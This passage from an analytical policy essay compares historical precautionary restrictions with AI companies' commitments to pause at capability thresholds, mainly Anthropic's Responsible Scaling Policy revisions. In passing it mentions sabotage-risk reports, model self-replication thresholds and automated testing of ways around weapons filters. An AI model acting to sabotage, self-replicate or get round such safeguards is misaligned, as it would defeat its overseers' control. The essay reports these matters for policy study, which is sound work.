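| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Commercial catch limits of zero, with a review by 1990 | Three quarters of the member governments voting |
| European hormone ban, extended to imports in 1989 | No growth hormones in cattle, and no meat from treated cattle | European legislators |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A cut of half in the main ozone-destroying chemicals, with reviews from 1990 | Two thirds of the parties, if they accounted for at least half of consumption |

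### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might spread disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

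The letter acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It asked scientists to wait until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, where scientists could discuss whether either condition for ending the pause had been met.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the participants agreed that most of the research should resume. They relied on the letter's second condition, because they thought they could contain the new organisms, partly by using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, although nobody had shown that the research was safe. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of risk, each with its own precautions.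 It called its classifications "interim assignments", to be revised up or down with experience, and recommended that protection be strictest at the beginning. Some experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, remained off limits.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar report in June 1976. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen.

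The NIH's revised guidelines did not take effect until January 1979. The agency had said it would revise the rules often but had not set a procedure for doing so. Opponents of the research therefore concentrated on procedure, and the agency had to complete an environmental impact statement, hold repeated public hearings and defend two lawsuits, one of which sought to stop a study designed to measure the risk. Fredrickson had avoided the formal procedures of regulatory agencies because he expected them to slow down revision, but the lack of a procedure also slowed it down.

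The NIH took 30 months to make the first revision to its recombinant DNA guidelines. The 1979 rules fixed this delay. Anyone could see a proposed change at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the decision. In the 30 months after the first revision, the agency removed most of the burden. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that in January 1980 the NIH relaxed the precautions for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

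Some of the pressure to relax the guidelines came from scientists who wanted to do the experiments. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making them voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee, which by then had more members from outside biology, instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

With hindsight, the NIH seems to have been right to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that scientists had carried out millions of experiments over 20 years without any documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, so they are not neutral judges of its success. Still, a record that long is strong evidence, provided that people would have noticed any accidents. Much of it dates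 from after the NIH relaxed its rules, so the earlier precautions cannot fully explain the lack of documented harm.

A restriction can be right even when the technology is probably safe, so the good outcome does not make the original pause on recombinant DNA a mistake. The pause lasted about seven months for most experiments, and Berg and Singer say scientists universally observed it. The two and a half years of frozen guidelines are harder to defend, because the people in charge already knew the rules were too strict.

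A statute might have lasted even longer. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Johnson notes that the proposals included a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because he worried about inflexible national laws based more on fear than on evidence.

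### The Delaney Clause

Congress chose that kind of inflexibility for food additives. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, no additive counts as safe if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. Judge Mary Schroeder's federal appeals court opinion in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Representative James Delaney replied that the door this had opened "should be slammed shut and locked".

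The clause arose partly from distrust of the regulator and partly from the state of the science. Scientists told Congress that they had no way to determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. The clause therefore lets officials judge whether a substance causes cancer, but not whether the risk is large enough to matter. New evidence can get a substance banned, but evidence that the risk is tiny has no effect.

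Pesticides were partly exempt. The clause applied to residues in processed food only when processing concentrated them above the legal limit for the raw crop, as can happen when a factory turns tomatoes into paste. Regulators set that limit by weighing risks against benefits.

By the 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could at least estimate how much cancer these residues might cause. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) used the agency's methods to compare several rules for 28 pesticides:

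- Zero tolerance for residues in processed foods would remove 55% of the estimated cancer risk. The rest came from foods that the agency treated as having no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables.
- Withdrawing permission wherever a pesticide's estimated risk on a crop exceeded one in a million, in raw and processed food together, would remove 98% of the risk. It would withdraw only 32% of the existing permissions.

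The rule that tolerated small risks would leave 2% of the estimated danger, compared with 45% under zero tolerance. The National Research Council warned that almost all of its figures were very uncertain, but it found a second problem that does not depend on exact numbers: if the EPA banned one fungicide, farmers might switch to a more dangerous one that the agency had not yet dealt with.

In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides caused cancer but continued to permit them because it considered the risk negligible. Opponents sued, and in 1992 a court overturned the decision. The EPA had argued that its approach was more sensible, but Judge Schroeder answered that neither the agency nor the court had the power to revise the law: "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

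The Supreme Court left the ruling in place. An EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had little option but to revoke the permissions (*Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*). Manufacturers and others objected, but the agency refused to delay the revocations (EPA, *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet; Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations*, 1994).

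Congress changed the law in 1996, by 417 votes to 0 in the House and without opposition in the Senate. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, shows that the change only took pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive. It did not repeal the Delaney Clause, although many newspapers reported that it had. Pesticide residues now had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which the committee's report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

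The change was a trade in which industry escaped zero tolerance in processed food, and environmental and consumer groups won a stricter standard for raw food and an additional margin of safety for children. The EPA also had to reassess every existing limit within ten years. Some campaigners still objected, and Turner quotes one group's complaint that 35 pesticides about to become illegal would stay in use.

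The clause still applies to other additives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. A separate bill to replace it with a negligible-risk standard never reached a committee vote. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew permission for Red No. 3, a dye for sweets and cakes, "as a matter of law" because high doses had caused cancer in male rats (FDA, 2025). The agency said that the hormonal mechanism responsible does not occur in humans, and that the available science does not support claims that the dye endangers people.

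The clause stopped an agency from allowing carcinogens in food, as intended, but it is less clear whether the agency needed to be stopped. Delaney might have refused to relax the clause even if he had seen the later evidence on pesticides, because he wanted to keep out carcinogens in any amount. But the witnesses in 1958 had favoured a complete ban because nobody could determine a safe dose, and that reason had weakened by 1988. The case for banning Red No. 3 is weaker still, because by the FDA's account the ban protects nobody, though the cost may be modest since companies can reformulate their products.

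### Commercial whaling

Unlike the Delaney Clause, the whaling moratorium had a review date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The provision required the Commission to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits, but it did not specify what finding would lead to a limit above zero.

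The Commission's scientists later wrote their own contingent rule, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a catch limit from surveys of a stock and records of past catches, and sets the limit lower when the surveys are less certain. It allows no catch from a stock below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it in computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases where the survey counts or catch records were wrong.

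Philip Hammond, the chairman of the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee, resigned in 1993 after the Commission declined to adopt the committee's procedure for setting catch limits. The Commission accepted the procedure the next year, but would not use it until governments had also agreed on a system of inspection. Negotiations over that system stalled in 2006, and the commercial catch limits are still zero.

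There were good reasons to want inspectors. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed more than 100,000 catches in earlier decades. No catch limit would work if whalers could cheat on that scale. But surveys and inspectors could not fully settle the dispute, because several governments oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are. Their objection resembles Sunstein's second idea of irreversibility, a loss that money cannot match.

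The International Whaling Commission's voting rules favoured governments that wanted to keep the moratorium on commercial whaling. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes, and without that majority the limit stays at zero. In 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Norway was exempt from the moratorium because it had formally objected, and had resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

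Whether the moratorium looks right in hindsight depends on its purpose. As a way to prevent the depletion of whale stocks, it has probably been stricter than necessary for some abundant species, such as Antarctic minke whales. But the evidence about minke whales also shows why caution was reasonable. In 1990 the scientists estimated that there were about 760,000 of them, and in 2012 they agreed on a figure of about 515,000 from later surveys. A quota based only on the first estimate could have been too high, and the procedure's margin for uncertainty was meant to allow for that kind of error.

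As a way to end most commercial whaling, the moratorium succeeded.

### Beef hormones and the duty to review

Trade law can require a government to look for new evidence, which goes further than a promise to consider it. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization agreement that the European Commission relied on in 2000 sets four conditions for restricting a product without a full risk assessment. The scientific evidence must be insufficient for such an assessment. The country must base the measure on the information it has, seek the information it lacks, and review the measure within a reasonable period.

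The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had already enforced the duty against Japan in 1999. Japan required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit, but after about four years under the duty it had not collected the evidence needed to justify the requirement. The Appellate Body ruled that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how difficult the missing evidence is to obtain.

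But a provisional measure does not lapse when that period ends. It stays in force unless another country brings a case and wins, and even a win may achieve little, as the European hormone ban shows.

European governments banned growth hormones for cattle in the 1980s and extended the ban to imported meat in 1989. When the United States and Canada challenged it, the EU defended the ban as a permanent measure rather than a provisional one under Article 5.7, so it needed a risk assessment. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the EU's studies dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general, not with residues in meat from treated cattle. It also held that the precautionary principle does not excuse a country from assessing the risk.

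The EU kept the ban. From 1999 the United States retaliated with 100% tariffs on about US$117 million of European goods a year, and Canada did the same on about C$11 million. In effect, the EU was paying to break a rule, as in the models of costly escape clauses. But much of the cost fell on exporters of products such as Roquefort cheese, so the officials who had chosen the ban had less reason to reconsider it.

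The EU commissioned 17 studies to get better evidence. Its scientific advisers concluded that one of the six hormones, oestradiol, can both start and promote tumours, and that the data on the other five were too limited for a full assessment. In 2003 the EU therefore made its ban on oestradiol permanent and declared the ban on the other five provisional.

In 2008 the Appellate Body found that it could not determine whether the new version was legal, because the lower panel had consulted experts whose impartiality was in doubt. It did clarify that new studies can make the evidence on a product insufficient again, even if they do not overturn the established science. A required review can therefore lead a country to restore a restriction as well as to lift one.

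The dispute ended with a 2009 agreement under which the EU let in more beef from untreated cattle and the United States dropped its tariffs, while the ban stayed. The provisional part of the ban is now more than 20 years old. The joint expert committee of two United Nations agencies considers residues of several of these hormones safe when farmers use the hormones properly, but the EU's advisers disagree, so it is still unsettled who was right. The case shows that a duty to review can produce research and a new legal justification without changing the restriction for the people it affects.

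### The Montreal Protocol

New evidence supported stricter limits after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At the time of signing, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not firmly established its cause. The Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level from mid-1998.

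Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene expert panels to report on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, though under the original terms that majority also had to account for at least half of total consumption. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and does not require ratification, though adding a new chemical does.

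Evidence that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer soon grew stronger. Measurements from aircraft linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most use of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They allowed exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and gave developing countries more time and money to comply.

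The ozone case is the easiest to judge. A 2022 scientific assessment for the parties to the Montreal Protocol projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol's 1987 limits would have been too weak if they had stayed fixed, because they would have allowed half of the original consumption to continue indefinitely, and chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere.

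### Why some restrictions changed and others did not

The whaling moratorium and the Montreal Protocol both required a review by 1990, but only the Protocol changed. Its expert panels and easier voting rule may have helped. Its parties also agreed about the aim, and manufacturers were developing substitutes that made stricter limits cheaper, whereas the whaling governments disagreed about whether anyone should hunt whales at all. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

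Comparisons within a single case are more informative because more stays the same. The NIH struggled to revise its guidelines before 1979 but revised them repeatedly afterwards, under the same director at first and with many of the same scientists. The new procedure probably helped, although experience was also accumulating and public fear was fading. With pesticides, the EPA was ready to accept negligible risks in 1988, but Congress did not allow this until 1996. The National Research Council had already published its comparison in 1987, so most of the delay came from the fact that Congress held the power to change the rule.

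None of the five restrictions is a clear case of officials lifting a limit too soon and causing serious harm, which is the main danger that binding is meant to prevent. The closest is the FDA's decision on Aramite, which came before the Delaney Clause. The cases are therefore better evidence of the harms of rigidity than of its benefits. A different selection could easily be better evidence of the benefits. Fisheries ministers, for example, have often set catch limits above the level their scientists advised, and some of the stocks have collapsed.

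## What happened when AI companies committed to pause at capability thresholds?

AI companies have mostly written the limits on their own work and can rewrite them, whereas whalers could not amend the whaling moratorium and food companies could not amend the Delaney Clause. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them when they wrote AI laws.

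### An if-then rule with an escape clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level paired dangerous abilities with a set of safeguards. If the models reached the abilities first, the company would have to stop until the safeguards were ready. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

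Williams and Freund report that a 2023 clause also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

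Unlike the 2023 escape clause, which covered a disaster, the 2024 clause covered something that could happen in an ordinary year, since several companies were training models of similar ability. An escape clause restrains a company only if the consequences deter the company from using it in ordinary times, and the main consequence of using this one was embarrassment.

The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, also gave the company more room for judgement. The 2023 version had specified tests in advance. The revision instead required the company to argue that each model was far enough from the threshold, because the company thought predefined tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. The company still had the burden of proof, but outsiders could no longer tell from a test score whether it had to act.

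Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had missed some of its own requirements. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company responded partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

Anthropic did make one change in 2024 because it had revised its view of the danger. It had originally planned stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and kept it only as a reason to do further testing.

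### Tighter safeguards on inconclusive evidence

In May 2025 Anthropic had to activate its third level of safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would not significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, to make models harder to steal. Anthropic did not have to pause, because these safeguards were ready.

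Eight days earlier, Anthropic had loosened the security standard it would soon have to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated spies working inside the company for a state, and version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that someone building a weapon was more likely to trick a model into answering despite its safeguards. This reasoning may be right, but Anthropic cited no new finding.

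Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the next version of the policy, says that nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial. It also could not show that the risk was low. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects AI companies to spend a long time in it.

The technology in the running example, with its 20% probability of danger, would be in the grey zone. It is worth restricting, but nobody could honestly tell a government that it is probably dangerous. Precautionary restrictions are meant for this situation, so being in the grey zone is a weak reason to leave a technology unrestricted. It is a stronger reason to doubt that one company's pause would persuade anybody else.

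### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite without the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

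Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including some states, became one of those recommendations. The safeguards from May 2025 stayed in force. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security and alignment research that are "not hard commitments".

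The new version also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not crossed. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it kept only a higher threshold, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress.

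### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He argued that the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. The goal of making models hard to misuse for weapons had given many teams in the company a reason to cooperate, and he doubted they would have achieved as much without it.

Anthropic based its next set of targets on what would keep the risk low, not on what the company could do. To meet them, it would have had to protect its models from theft by states. Its leaders thought models could well reach the relevant abilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause that might last for years. Staff lost their sense of urgency. They could either try long shots that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline did not arrive.

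Karnofsky also thought that the prospect of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he described enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will lose 10 units if it stays silent about a threshold it has crossed. If declaring the threshold crossed forces a pause that makes the company lose 8, it will declare only when it puts the probability of having crossed above 80%. If declaring only requires it to publish a report, and it loses 1 by doing so, it will declare at any probability above 10%. A milder consequence therefore leads the company to warn earlier, but the warning then protects people less.

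Finally, Karnofsky expected some rivals to treat one company's pause as an opportunity, and most of the public to see it as a false alarm. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but they depended on politics and on what evidence others would find convincing. He had very little confidence that anybody could write them down in advance. Any contingent rule has this problem, because its drafters might leave out the finding that turns out to matter.

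### The critics' case

Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the policy as a firmer commitment. One recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a first attempt to change a lot. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

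The policy was never as binding as these readers thought, because Anthropic could release itself at any time, like Schelling's smoker. A company that lets recruits and officials overlook this gains their trust with no downside until it changes the terms.

The loss then falls partly on other people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises in a way that makes later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. A joint pause requires each company to believe the others' commitments, and all of them now have a reason to doubt a rival's written policy.

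Critics also used the point about distorted assessments to argue that if a company cannot trust itself to measure a model honestly when the result could hurt it, somebody else should do the measuring. thezvi's follow-up to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts this problem as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed. In the example with invented numbers, an outside assessor who loses nothing from a pause could declare the threshold at 10% even if the company would lose 8. The commitment to pause would remain, but the company's potential loss would no longer distort the assessment. Karnofsky replied to proposals of this kind that outside review of risk reports was still experimental, and that few organisations were both expert and free of ties to the company.

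### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. In their view the company had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind and, as Anthropic sees it, losing its ability to do safety research.
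- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the risk.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They already thought a pause was unlikely. But they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

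The third option has the same fault they find in the second. Under the current policy, Anthropic may still justify proceeding with a dangerous model by pointing to the danger from other companies' models. It has to admit in the Risk Report that the overall risk is high, and the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These conditions make the argument more visible but no less tempting.

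The three options also leave out some intermediate ones. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have depended on what rivals did.

### Which reasons were new evidence?

Almost none of the reasons for dropping the pause were evidence that the danger was smaller than people had thought in 2023. The main new finding was that careful research had failed to resolve the uncertainty about biological risk. That was no reason to relax the biological safeguards, and Anthropic did not relax them. Karnofsky did not think current systems posed a high risk, but he did not present the change as a response to good news.

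His points about achievable targets and distorted assessments come from experience with the policy, so they count as learning, but about rule design rather than about AI. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the company activated the new safeguards, so the later experience strengthened a view he already held. These lessons explain the Risk Reports and the Roadmap well. They do not show that the company had to drop its commitment to pause, since an outside assessor or a more achievable security standard would also have addressed them.

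Anthropic gave the most prominence to the remaining reasons, competition and politics. It argues that if one developer paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. In the same week, the US defence secretary was threatening Anthropic's military contracts over limits on how the armed forces could use its models. That dispute is unlikely to have caused the change, because Karnofsky had started work on it a year earlier.

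Competition can be a sound reason. Suppose that in the running example rivals would cause nine tenths of the harm whatever Anthropic did. Its own release would then add only 10 to the harm from a dangerous technology, not 100. If the release still brought the full benefit of 10, going ahead would be worth

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q,

which is positive whenever the probability of danger, q, is below 50%. The usual break-even point is 9%.

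But rivals would probably supply most of the benefit as well. If they supplied nine tenths of it, Anthropic's release would be worth

(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q,

and the break-even point would go back to 9%. The argument from competition therefore works only if a careful company contributes something that its rivals would not. Anthropic's answer is its safety research and its influence on the industry and on policy. That may be true, but a company has every reason to overrate its own importance, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

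The rivalry was also foreseeable. The 2023 escape clause covered it and allowed a retreat only in an emergency. The 2024 clause might have allowed one in 2026, but Anthropic did not use it. The company said that the situation it feared, in which responsible developers paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise before anyone had to decide whether the agreed conditions for breaking it had been met.

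Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause later. He thought nobody would be alarmed if Anthropic invoked it, and that other companies would conclude that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. METR's original 2023 proposal was more demanding and would have required a company that used such a clause to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

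Nobody can tell from the policy's text whether its 2023 drafters would have agreed to the change if they had seen how things stood in 2026, because the policy recorded neither how much risk the company would accept nor how much it would give up to avoid falling behind. Karnofsky says he never expected such policies to cause a substantial voluntary pause, but many of the people who defended the policy in public plainly did expect the company to pause if it had to.

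### What the company did at the next threshold

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

The threshold for automated research proved harder to define. Version 3.1 specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed it by as much. It also required the full Risk Report to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

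By then Anthropic was close to the threshold, which was a twofold acceleration in progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's August report. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had now crossed it. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish which side of the threshold a company is on, so the grey zone is not limited to biology.

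On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model did not seem to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that the company had met it "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall rate of progress. But the forecasts behind the decision are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

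Karnofsky had expected a declaration like this one to force a pause or a slowdown under the old policy. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans, which include ambitious security research, a complete log of important activity in its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Anthropic must also let an outsider review its Risk Reports.

The episode fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will declare a threshold more readily when less depends on it. It fits the critics' account equally well, since the company withdrew the burdensome consequence nine months before it would have applied. The episode is not a clean test of either, because a company about to sell shares can be sued for hiding something important from investors, which gives it another reason to declare a threshold.

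The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The company wanted the system to match or exceed everything that participants in its public reward programme could find, and judged that it had met this goal almost three months early. This supports the claim that setting achievable goals gets work done, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if it missed a goal that mattered.

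Whether to pause is now a matter of discretion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has also slowed down without a rule requiring it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

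### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers cases where another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them.

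| Policy | What triggers a change | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
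| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt the measures itself |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety | Must delay development until its own safety case is strong enough, or its safeguards match theirs |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those that let a company lower its safeguards. It requires proof of what the rival has done and ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the rival's standards. That minimum could still be very low if the rival had hardly any safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, because it specifies no triggering event and sets no limit on the response.

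Anthropic's current clause works in the opposite direction. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it is well ahead. With perfect information, the two rules could lead to much the same safeguards. But companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell whether its conditions apply. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old rule would have kept the strong ones.

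The condition for a company in the lead is also hard to meet, because it requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. According to Mathur, Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a lead that short will seldom have such evidence.

When every company's safeguards depend on everyone else's, two outcomes can sustain themselves, as in Obstfeld's model of exchange rates. No company has grounds to use the clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if each expects the others to keep theirs strong, but all of them have grounds if each expects the others to weaken theirs. The companies can move from one outcome to the other without learning anything new about how dangerous AI is.

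## Who should be able to lift or extend an AI restriction?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their most advanced work several times in 2026, and each company kept the power to decide when to resume. Congress is now considering bills that would give part of that power to the government. Any such arrangement must specify who can lift or extend a restriction, what evidence they must see first, and what happens if they do nothing.

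### When nobody acts

Legislatures and agencies often fail to reach a decision. When that happens, a restriction with an expiry date ends, while one that continues by default stays in place.

Suppose that in the running example a legislature always makes the right decision when it acts, but fails to act 30% of the time. If the restriction continues by default, inaction does harm only after a clear test result, because a safe technology stays blocked, so the policy is worth 0.7 × 5.6, or 3.9. If the restriction expires by default, inaction does harm only after a bad result. Lifting the restriction then loses 17.6, so the policy is worth 5.6 − 0.3 × 17.6, or 0.3.

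An expiry date can still be better if bad results attract much more attention than good ones. If the legislature overlooks 60% of good results but only 10% of bad ones, letting the restriction continue by default is worth 2.2 and an expiry date is worth 3.8. In this example, the expiry date is better whenever the legislature is more than about three times as likely to overlook a good result as a bad one. This can happen, as when Congress took nine years to relax the Delaney Clause for pesticides after the National Research Council published its comparison.

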